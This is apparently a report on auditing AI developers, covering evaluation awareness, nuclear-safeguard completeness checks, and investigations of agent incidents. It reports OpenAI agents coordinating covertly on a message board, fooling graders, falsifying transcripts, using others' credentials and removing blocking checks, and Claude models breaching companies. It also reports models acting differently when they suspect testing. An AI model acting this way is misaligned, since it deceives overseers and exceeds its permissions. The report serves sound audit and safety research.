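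### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Models that mention a test may behave better simply because the tests they recognise are easier. To show that recognition causes the difference, researchers have to change how much the model recognises the test while keeping the task the same.

Apollo edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 to test how awareness of being tested affects its behavior. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%, so in this case awareness made the model look better than it was.

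Researchers can also compare the model's activations on prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then directly suppress the difference while the model works. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator, but other tests showed little effect, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Claude Mythos Preview reacted in much the same way, with little change in deception or power-seeking, according to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*.

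Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may help more with misuse in real life than tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing this step removes a safeguard that would also work with real users. The experiment's results are consistent with both explanations.

A much simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, and in some runs added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 53% instead of 57%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very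 tentative, but anyone who can query a model can repeat the experiment. A small change like Fable 5.1's is hard to interpret, because the model may ignore the added sentence or may already have recognised the test without it.

Models also respond to statements about monitoring. Researchers in India gave ten mostly older models a rule to follow and told them either that their answers might be monitored or that they might not be. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports that compliance differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

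In other studies, recognition made little difference. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), as reported in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grades, with "only modest behavioral effects". Nayan and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A high awareness rate therefore doesn't show that a model behaves differently when tested, but it is a reason to check.

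Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In the November study, OpenAI used a safety test to measure how often six models heeded warnings, and compared the results with their behavior in similar situations from real use of Codex, its programming tool. All six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The reasoning text suggested why. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of them. The test cases only approximately matched the real sessions, and the comparison covered only six models. Even so, an auditor who assumed that models always behave better in tests would have misread these results.

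This is why cheema objects to Anthropic's latest figures. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, Mythos 5.2's internal signs of test awareness were connected to a specific choice. According to cheema, the system card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the effect. A model that suspects a test might take extra care, or it might act recklessly because it thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic's guidelines allow Claude to point out a suspected test but ask it to behave the same way regardless. An auditor can adopt the same standard and measure how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, because that change matters more than the awareness itself.

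### Whether the change hides a failure

Even in the o3 result, awareness of testing made the failure look smaller but didn't hide it. Removing the talk of tests nearly doubled the rate of covert actions, but anyone who saw the original 13.2% would already have known that the model had a problem.

In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of tasks with tempting shortcuts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. On most of the tasks it hardly cheated. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark that had exploitable flaws, and in some other runs it misdescribed its own solution so convincingly that peralice at first suspected a fault in the automatic grader. Peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and mainly avoids the traps that are easy to recognise. If that is right, the tasks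 with tempting shortcuts understated how often it cheats. However, this conclusion rests on a single ordinary benchmark task, and peralice has since become less sure how to interpret the results.

A failure that a test misses can become known only if it shows up somewhere else. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR pointed to examples of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and thought that similar behaviour might remain undiscovered. METR's main disagreement with the report was about the assessment's sensitivity, since evaluation awareness might have weakened its results. METR didn't show that this awareness caused the misses.

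METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR was relying on evidence from public use to support test results, but that evidence was also incomplete, as the January break-in later showed. Heidari and colleagues describe a more drastic response, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

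If an auditor can estimate the size of the effect, a clean result may still be useful. Suppose a model misbehaves k times as often in real use as in a test that it recognises. After n clean test runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n for the failure rate in the test, so the limit for real use is

3k/n.

With 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1% if k is 1. If k is 5, about the ratio in peralice's experiment with the extra sentence, the limit rises to 0.5%. These limits hold only if k is about right for the behaviour in question, and a value measured on shortcuts may be wrong for sabotage. If a model misbehaves only when it isn't being tested, as the Volkswagens did, k has no upper limit and no number of clean runs can limit how often the model misbehaves outside tests.

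### Remedies and the access they need

There are four main ways to deal with evaluation awareness, and they require very different access.

| Remedy | Access the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More realistic tests | Queries, and preferably records of real incidents | A newer model may notice clues that an older one missed |
| Replaying real usage | Real conversations, usually from the developer | Simulated parts of the replay can give it away |
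| Examining internals | Activations, and a way to alter them | Detection is unreliable, and suppressing awareness may change other behaviour |
| Reviewing real transcripts | Logs of internal or customer use | Someone has to use the model first, and rare failures may not have happened yet |

An auditor needs the least access to use realistic tests. Li and colleagues have published their software, so an auditor with ordinary query access can check how easily models recognise a test before relying on it. Many tests are very easy to recognise. On some of the study's benchmarks, three leading models labelled the transcripts as tests more than 83% of the time on average.

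Records of real incidents help an auditor write better tests. OpenAI built tests from the failures of a long-running agent and found that improving the agent's results on them also led to safer behaviour in real use, which is good evidence that the tests measured something relevant. But OpenAI warns that a test environment that seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Typical signs of a test include invented data, inconsistent replies from software tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction.

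To replay real usage, an auditor takes an actual conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. The user's words are genuine, and the auditor can do this before the model's release. Replaying an agent's work is harder because somebody has to simulate its tools, and OpenAI found that inconsistencies in the simulated tools' outputs can reveal the simulation. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from another model. When Li and colleagues asked models whether such conversations were tests, the answers depended partly on which model had written the original replies, even after the new model had rewritten the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the new model's own family, which most auditors would have to request from the developer.

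Apollo argues that outside evaluators now need access to the internals. Its May 2026 proposal asks for

- the raw reasoning text and intermediate activations
- permission to fine-tune the model
- versions with fewer safeguards
- a way to suppress the model's awareness of tests, if the developer has one.

Outside auditors would receive whatever kinds of access the developer's own testers had used, unless the developer could show that the auditors didn't need it or that something else would work as well. This seems reasonable, because Anthropic supported its assessment of Opus 4.6 with experiments on the model's activations, and an auditor who could only query the model couldn't have repeated them.

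Apollo also wants evaluators to assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness materially affects every black-box result. The first assumption is prudent, but the second goes further than the evidence. In several studies the effect was small, and in OpenAI's comparison it was the opposite of the one Apollo worries about. Deeper access would let auditors measure the effect instead of assuming it, but they would have to check that the intervention changed only the model's awareness. Heidari and colleagues found that strong changes to a model's activations could damage its performance, and one model sometimes returned empty answers.

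Reviewing real transcripts is closest to what the engineers did with the Volkswagens. The auditor doesn't have to make a test look real, because nothing is staged. The model may still mistake real use for a test, since OpenAI's models mentioned a test in up to 23.5% of the real sessions, but it makes the same mistake with customers. Internal use can supply transcripts before the public release.

An auditor could ask a developer to repeat OpenAI's comparison for another kind of behaviour. The auditor would choose the behaviour, the rule for matching test cases with real sessions, and the method for grading both. The developer could run the comparison on anonymised sessions and report the failure rates in testing and in real use, with a sample for the auditor to check. If the rate is higher in real use, dividing it by the test rate gives an estimate of k.

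A comparison like this covers only behaviour the auditor has thought of. In December 2026, OpenAI described combining fixed tests and monitoring of real use with AI agents that try to provoke failures. According to Infobae, these agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records. These findings don't show how often such behaviour happens in real use, but the auditor can look for it in the logs.

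The engineers in West Virginia didn't need Volkswagen's permission to put an instrument in one of its cars. An outside auditor can likewise build realistic tests without a developer's help, but can't read transcripts of real use unless the developer provides them.

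## Finding what the audited party has not declared

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a list of 40 training runs from last quarter. The auditor picks ten, compares them with the logs and finds all ten accurate. This checks whether the listed entries are correct, but the result would have been the same if the developer had carried out a 41st run and left it off the list. To check whether the list is complete, the auditor has to start from another source, perhaps the computing bill or a folder of saved models, and see whether everything found there is on the list.

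Many reviews of AI developers check only whether the developer's statements are correct. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the report that Anthropic had written, and call the review relatively lightweight. Like other reviewers who work only from documents, they could not have found an incident missing from the report.

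Nuclear inspectors learned this distinction the hard way, and their methods for dealing with it are the most developed.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the safeguards agreements that most countries have signed since the early 1970s, a government declares its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that none of it has gone missing. The inspectors draw up a balance for each part of a site:

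material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

With perfect measurements and no losses, the result is zero. Inspectors can get close to this in a store of fuel rods, which they can count. This is much harder in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to separate the plutonium. The plutonium is in tanks, powders and pipe residues, and every measurement has an error.

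The inspectors also have to decide how large a loss matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

Suppose a large plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the standard error of its annual balance is 1% of that, a figure the IAEA has long used for such plants, the error is 80 kg. Inspectors who accept a 5% rate of false alarms will raise an alarm when more than about 132 kg seems to be missing. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the real loss has to be about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. The theft of one significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

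Drawing up the balance every month lets inspectors detect a loss as small as about 22 kg with the same confidence, if the error stays at 1% of what passes through. But a thief could still avoid detection by taking a small amount each month.

Seals and cameras help with what the balance can't resolve. An inspector measures a container, seals it and points a camera at it. If the seal is intact months later and the recording shows that nobody touched the container, the old measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If inspectors lose it, they have to measure everything again.

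### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had declared the highly enriched uranium fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they accounted for all of this fuel. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider inspection powers in Iraq. Within months, its inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had never entered.

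The material balance had worked correctly throughout. Iraq's secret uranium was not counted in the opening stock, the arrivals, the departures or the closing stock, so it couldn't produce a discrepancy. More accurate scales or stronger seals on the declared fuel would not have revealed it.

The IAEA had the legal right to request special inspections at other places, but it had never used it to visit an undeclared site, and it had little information of its own about where to look. The routine visits could still help detect the diversion of declared fuel. Iraq had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from that fuel, and the next inspection would have revealed the missing uranium, but by then Iraq might have had months to work on the bomb.

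### Comparing a declaration with the traces of production

Inspectors can test whether a declaration is complete by comparing it with physical evidence, as the IAEA did in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Plutonium changes composition as it ages, and the inspectors' samples indicated several operations over several years. The waste didn't match the declared plutonium either. The IAEA asked to visit two sites it suspected held more waste, and North Korea refused.

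South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons and cooperated with inspectors. They used the old operating records of its enrichment plant to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, then compared this with the amount South Africa had declared. They were again comparing the declared product with something that production leaves behind, but this time the people who had run the plant helped them.

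In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their basic safeguards agreement. Countries that adopt it have to declare more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, or with as little as two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. The broader declarations give inspectors more entries to compare with one another. For example, inspectors can ask why a country that makes thousands of centrifuges has declared no enrichment plant.

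The inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth and send the dust to a laboratory. Enrichment releases uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which are very difficult to remove completely. In 2003 the IAEA wanted to take samples at a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, where Iran said it had never used nuclear material. Iran delayed the visit and renovated the building, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

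Some of the particles were more highly enriched than those tests could explain. Iran said they had come into the country on second-hand parts, and the IAEA later found that the evidence largely supported this. Inspectors can therefore learn from a trace that a declaration is incomplete without learning what is missing.

For a country with only the basic agreement, the IAEA concludes that the declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use only if the country also has an Additional Protocol and the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. An AI auditor could likewise distinguish between conclusions about the runs on the developer's list and conclusions about all the developer's runs.

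### The gap in Iran's records

Under the nuclear deal of 2015, the IAEA could also monitor Iran's production of centrifuge parts. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and withheld the camera recordings from the inspectors. In June 2022 it had the cameras removed. The IAEA has since reported that it lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, some of their main parts, heavy water and uranium concentrate.

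Once switched on, new cameras would record Iran's centrifuge production, but they couldn't show how many centrifuges it made while no cameras were running. Iran could state a number, but the inspectors would have to check it against purchases, factory records and whatever centrifuges they could count, and some doubt would remain.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The IAEA reported in November 2025 that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the enriched uranium previously declared at the affected sites, and that verification was long overdue. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% just before the attacks. At 60% enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

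### Three investigators at OpenAI

The three outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face started from records that OpenAI had selected, so they too had to work out what was missing. Two were from METR, and the third was a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their work in unusual detail, so the investigation can be examined as an audit.

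| Condition | Terms | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits | AI agents did most of the reading |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July 2026, set by OpenAI | Earlier and later activity lay outside the investigation |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance | The list left out causes, safeguards and OpenAI's response |
| Main model | No queries | The investigators couldn't test how it would act in other situations |
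| Infrastructure | No direct access; they could request data | They depended on OpenAI to run each search |

The seven questions concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

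OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator control of the Artifactory server that day, and 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The investigators' own evidence supported the end date. Checking the start date was outside their remit, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later.

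These transcripts were often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had AI agents read them and pick out passages for people to check. OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 in computing credits they used. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. One reading agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't realise for some time. The investigators also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

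### How the choice of transcripts changed the findings

OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had chosen them by searching for signs of intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's web addresses or to the software flaws the agents had exploited. On the last evening of the first visit, the investigators also received the full contents of the agents' main message board.

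The message board gave the investigators a second record to compare with the transcripts. During their second visit, in early August, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. OpenAI estimated that the transcripts, which had been selected to capture the attack, contained only roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

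For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location and the two letters that began the agents' messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the main model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | First selection | Second selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Signs of intrusion | Contact with the message board |
| Transcripts | About 285 | 1,196 |
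| Estimated share of activity on the board | About 30% | A little over 90% |
| What the investigators could establish | The kinds of message on the board and some of the agents' reasoning | Who wrote and read the messages, and how the attack developed |

After the second visit, Wijk and colleagues were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With the larger set, they could follow projects in which dozens or hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the program that scored their tests. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 joined an attack that grew out of one of these projects. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. A search for signs of intrusion tends to find the break-in but miss the days of work that led to it.

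The larger set also revealed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this.

The new selection rule accounts for only part of the improvement. The investigators also had more time than on their first visit and could process ten times as much text per minute. But the transcripts of the messages' authors were not among the first 285, so the investigators could not have read them on that visit, however much time they had.

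The auditors got the larger dataset partly because they had measured what was missing. On 3 August they proposed collecting more data but said they could continue without it if their report described the gap. OpenAI chose to continue without it. The auditors' next draft warned that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked this itself, then invited them back with more data. A company can dismiss a general request for more access more easily than a specific finding that the auditors identified the writers of only 3 out of 15 messages.

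### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators repeated the test on the larger set. They drew 100 messages at random from those written between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that had produced each message. It found the exact action for 93. For another six, it identified an agent in the set but not the action, mostly because the transcript had ended early or a restart of the agent's environment had wiped part of it. It could not identify the author of the remaining message.

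With one failure in 100, an auditor can be 95% confident that at least about 95% of the messages came from agents in the set. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the share is well over 95%. They estimate that the transcripts recorded a smaller share of the activity, a little over 90%, because of the missing pieces.

This was a good test that other auditors could copy, but it measures completeness only for activity involving the message board. The second selection consisted of transcripts that mentioned the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would therefore be missing from both the transcripts and the messages used to check them, and the test would still give 99 out of 100.

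The two sets together came to about 1,300 transcripts, so on these rounded figures the second search missed roughly 100 of the 285 transcripts in the first set. Some of these may have matched the first search only because they mentioned a Hugging Face address, while others may have belonged to agents that took part by another route.

The test also sampled messages rather than agents, so busy agents were more likely to appear in it. Suppose 100 agents had each written one message and all their transcripts were missing. With roughly 63,000 messages on the board, a sample of 100 would have about a one-in-seven chance of including any of theirs. An agent that read the board but never wrote on it could not appear at all. To find agents like these, an auditor could sample at random from a list of every agent that connected to the server.

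The investigators knew that the agents had channels other than the board. The same agents had set up another message board on the server about five hours earlier, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. This was consistent with what the investigators understood, but they hadn't examined it carefully.

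The auditors checked what their filter had excluded. The part of the server that held the board contained about 20 million entries, of which only 1.2 million began with the two letters that marked a message. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the rest. These entries did not look like deliberate messages, but more than 90% of a random sample related to agents cheating on hacking tasks. The filter had successfully found messages but excluded extensive evidence of other misconduct.

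### What lay outside the investigation

OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of the company's systems after 13 July. The investigation covered neither period. The investigators also could not examine whether agents had used the same board to attack targets unconnected with Hugging Face, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

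The later period also affects the evidence about the earlier one, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained permissions that might have let them delete messages. The investigators thought a significant deletion unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI had not declared all of its agents' activity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story, reports that the agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters had reported it, about a week after the investigators published their findings. The investigators could have answered all seven of their questions perfectly and still have missed it.

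Critics said the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Some asked why the investigators had looked at only one week when agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure in other weeks. One argued that the cause could not be found in transcripts that began after the agents had learned to cooperate, and that the investigators should have insisted on the earlier ones or withdrawn. Others objected to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, since a model that had joined in the misconduct might cover for other agents. Critics also worried that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for their next invitation will accept terms they should refuse.

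Wijk and colleagues had stated most of these limits themselves. They reply that nobody could have read so much material in the time available without AI, and that OpenAI was forthcoming, invited them back twice and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They admit that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions and think the investigation sets a strong precedent.

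The critics are right about the scope, because an investigation of one week can't show whether that week was exceptional. Treating this one as a general account of OpenAI's agents is the same mistake as treating the inspections at Tuwaitha as an account of Iraq. But if the investigators had withdrawn, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's own report. For that week, the investigation produced strong evidence of what the agents did, with a measured estimate of how much was missing. Its evidence that agents rarely tried to hide from people is weaker, because it relies on GPT-5.6 Sol having recognised such attempts.

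### The investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic's first review of Claude's break-ins may also have missed some. It covered tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it relied on an AI agent to find them. Such tests are hard to identify when the internet access results from a set-up mistake. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the tests had known that the machines were online.

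The search that followed covered 481 million transcripts, with transcripts from many tests unrelated to hacking, from training environments, and from the logs of agents that work for other agents. But it covered only records that Anthropic had. Anthropic notes that its assessment left out another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

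In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. These terms are broader than OpenAI's in that METR can look for incidents that nobody has declared. The Indian Express points out that METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is separate from this work, so that report doesn't show whether there were only four incidents.

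### Completeness checks for an AI developer

An auditor can draw up a balance for computing power much as the IAEA does for plutonium:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared runs − service to customers − idle time − maintenance.

A developer with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the standard error of the balance is 0.5%, or 360,000 chip-hours, the auditor has a 95% chance of detecting hidden use of about 1.2 million chip-hours, with a 5% rate of false alarms. This equals about 1,650 chips running all month, so a secret training run on 5,000 chips would be easy to detect. A one-day test on 200 chips would use only 4,800 chip-hours, which is too little to distinguish from measurement error, although a test of that size could still do serious harm.

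The auditor must therefore decide in advance what counts as a significant quantity, and needs other checks for anything smaller. The balance also leaves out chips that the developer rents elsewhere, unless the auditor adds the invoices from cloud companies.

Each check below starts from a record that exists for some other purpose and works back to the developer's list of models and runs.

| Start from | Compare with | What a mismatch may reveal | What the check can miss |
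|---|---|---|---|
| Chip use and cloud invoices | Declared runs | A large undeclared training run | Small tests; chips paid for by someone else |
| Active accounts, access keys and saved models | Declared models and their owners | A model or agent that nobody listed | Agents that share one account |
| Network connections | Declared runs and their permissions | A test that reached the internet | Traffic through a permitted server |
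| Staff interviews | Declared models, tests and incidents | An abandoned run or a result left out of a report | Work known to very few people |
| Records of outside testers and companies that report attacks | Declared tests and incidents | An event the developer missed or left out | Events that outsiders missed too |

Outsiders can already obtain some of these records, as METR did for its November assessment of Anthropic. But according to The Indian Express, the names METR was given for the unreleased models were not the ones Anthropic uses internally. An auditor who has to match a list of models with computing records needs the internal names, or at least a key that links them to the names on the list. Otherwise "Model 3" on the list could correspond to any of several entries in the logs.

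The network check can work like the test at OpenAI. The auditor picks 100 outgoing connections at random and tries to trace each to a declared run. If all 100 match, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for the share of connections that come from undeclared runs. The auditor should repeat the check on a random sample of accounts, because a sample of connections will mostly come from the busiest systems.

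Interviews work best if the auditor asks open questions before showing anyone the list of declared runs. An engineer who is asked to confirm a list of 40 runs will probably confirm it, but one who is first asked which models they used last month and which tests they stopped early may mention a run that isn't on the list.

Two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of what is on neither. Biologists use this method to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the security team has recorded a incidents, the auditor's own search finds b, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

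a × b / m.

With 30 incidents on the first list, 40 on the second and 20 on both, the estimated total is 60. The two lists contain 50 different incidents, so about ten remain unfound. The formula assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. In practice, both lists tend to contain the most obvious incidents, which makes the estimate too low. The formula would be of no use for Anthropic's wider search, because that search was not independent of the first.

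Most mismatches will have ordinary explanations, such as a mislabelled account or a run that crashed after a minute. The auditor and the developer can agree beforehand how long the developer has to explain each one. The auditor can then check a sample of the explanations and publish the number of mismatches still unexplained at the deadline.

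## Obtaining evidence from its source

The German payments company Wirecard claimed to hold €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, in bank accounts that turned out not to exist. It said the money came from business that partner companies handled for it abroad, and that trustees held the money, first at a bank in Singapore and later at two banks in the Philippines.

EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about ten years. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that for three of those years EY had not asked the Singapore bank whether it held the money, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. That month the two Philippine banks told EY that its documents about accounts there were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard filed for insolvency about a week after making the problem public.

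EY could not tell from the screenshots in its files whether the account was real, because the people who supplied them could also have faked them. Closer study might have exposed a careless forgery but not a good one. A reply from the bank would show whether the account existed, provided that it came from someone entitled to answer for the bank. Even this check can fail. Both Philippine banks said that junior employees appeared to have been involved in the forged papers.

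The international auditing standard on external confirmations, ISA 505, deals with this risk by putting the auditor in control of the exchange. The auditor decides what to ask and whom, checks the address, sends the request, and has the reply sent directly to them. If the company's managers refuse to allow a request, the auditor has to ask why and look for other evidence. ISA 505 doesn't require auditors to confirm every bank balance. The PCAOB's American standard, revised in 2023, is stricter about cash held by third parties, requiring auditors to confirm it or obtain equally direct evidence from the third party's own records.

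AI auditors mostly receive their evidence the way EY did. The developer supplies the model, runs the queries and hands over the logs. The evidence can be wrong even when the developer is honest, because an employee can mistakenly export the wrong folder or connect the auditor to last month's version.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

An auditor who tested a model before release can later query the public service and compare the answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to one question don't show that the model has changed. The auditor has to compare many answers from before and after release.

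Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, whose survey of Llama services came up earlier, used a simple measure of similarity: the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Let S(P,P) be the average similarity between two answers from the reference model, S(Q,Q) the average between two answers from the service, and S(P,Q) the average between one of each. The distance between the two sources is

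S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2 × S(P,Q).

If both sources run the same model with the same settings, the three averages differ only by chance, and the distance is close to zero. The auditor calculates how large a distance chance would produce and raises an alarm if the measured distance is larger.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The altered models in this trial either put a hidden watermark in their text or had been quantized, meaning their weights were stored less precisely to save memory. The test did much worse on the mildest form of quantization. It recognised nearly all swaps between different models and detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time. An audit of a commercial service cost less than a dollar.

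A provider can make detection harder by substituting only some of the answers. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, simulated a service that sent 20% of requests to a quantized model, the same test did no better than chance. Other simple checks failed too. Classifiers trained to distinguish a quantized model's text from the original's were right about half the time. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family and maker, and a hidden instruction can change the answer. Even with the randomness turned off, commercial services never exactly reproduced the answers the researchers generated on their own machines.

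Newer tests allow for harmless differences between services. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, requires the weights of the model the service claims to run. The auditor measures how surprising each answer is under that model. A provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method adjusts for a common shift and then counts the answers that still look odd. It compares this count with a threshold based on honest services with many different settings.

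On 26 apparently honest services, 200 requests produced a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. The developers of the method then simulated services that substituted 10% of the answers. These are some of the detection rates:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | A DeepSeek model | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | A smaller Qwen model | 83% | 99% |
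| Qwen3.8-27B | The previous Qwen release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The previous Qwen release, from Qwen's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | A Gemma model of a different design | 89% | 100% |

The lowest detection rate stayed at zero with 400 requests and rose only to 7% when the service substituted a quarter of its answers. Safety auditors are often interested in closely related models like these, such as a version from before the latest safety training. *API-TAIL* also counts some quantized versions as honest, so an auditor who wants to detect those needs another test. Under the same strict limit on false alarms, the 2024 test detected none of the 10% substitutions.

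Auditors and customers usually don't have the weights of a commercial model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a suspect service with a trusted one. The test repeatedly asks both to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. With five such questions and 250 requests, it detected complete substitution at a high rate across 240 pairs of models, for less than five cents an audit. But a small change of settings can also trigger an alarm. The test compares only behaviour, so it can't show whether a difference comes from the weights, a hidden instruction or an added search tool.

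The trusted service is normally the developer's own, which does not help when the developer is being audited. An auditor with pre-release access can solve this by recording the tested model's favourites during the audit and querying the public service afterwards from an ordinary customer account. The account needs to be ordinary because a provider that recognises the auditor's questions can send them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could do this with their own questions. The auditor also cannot query a model that only the developer's staff use, unless the developer provides access.

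### Are the answers those the system really gives?

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and alter what the auditor sees. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used when searching its public library of adverts for scams. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts it found. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* to show how little a company has to fix if it knows what the auditor will ask.

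They work this out for a test of whether a system approves two groups of people at equal rates. Suppose the auditor submits 200 people from each group to the system, and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so the provider can pass by changing two of the 400 answers.

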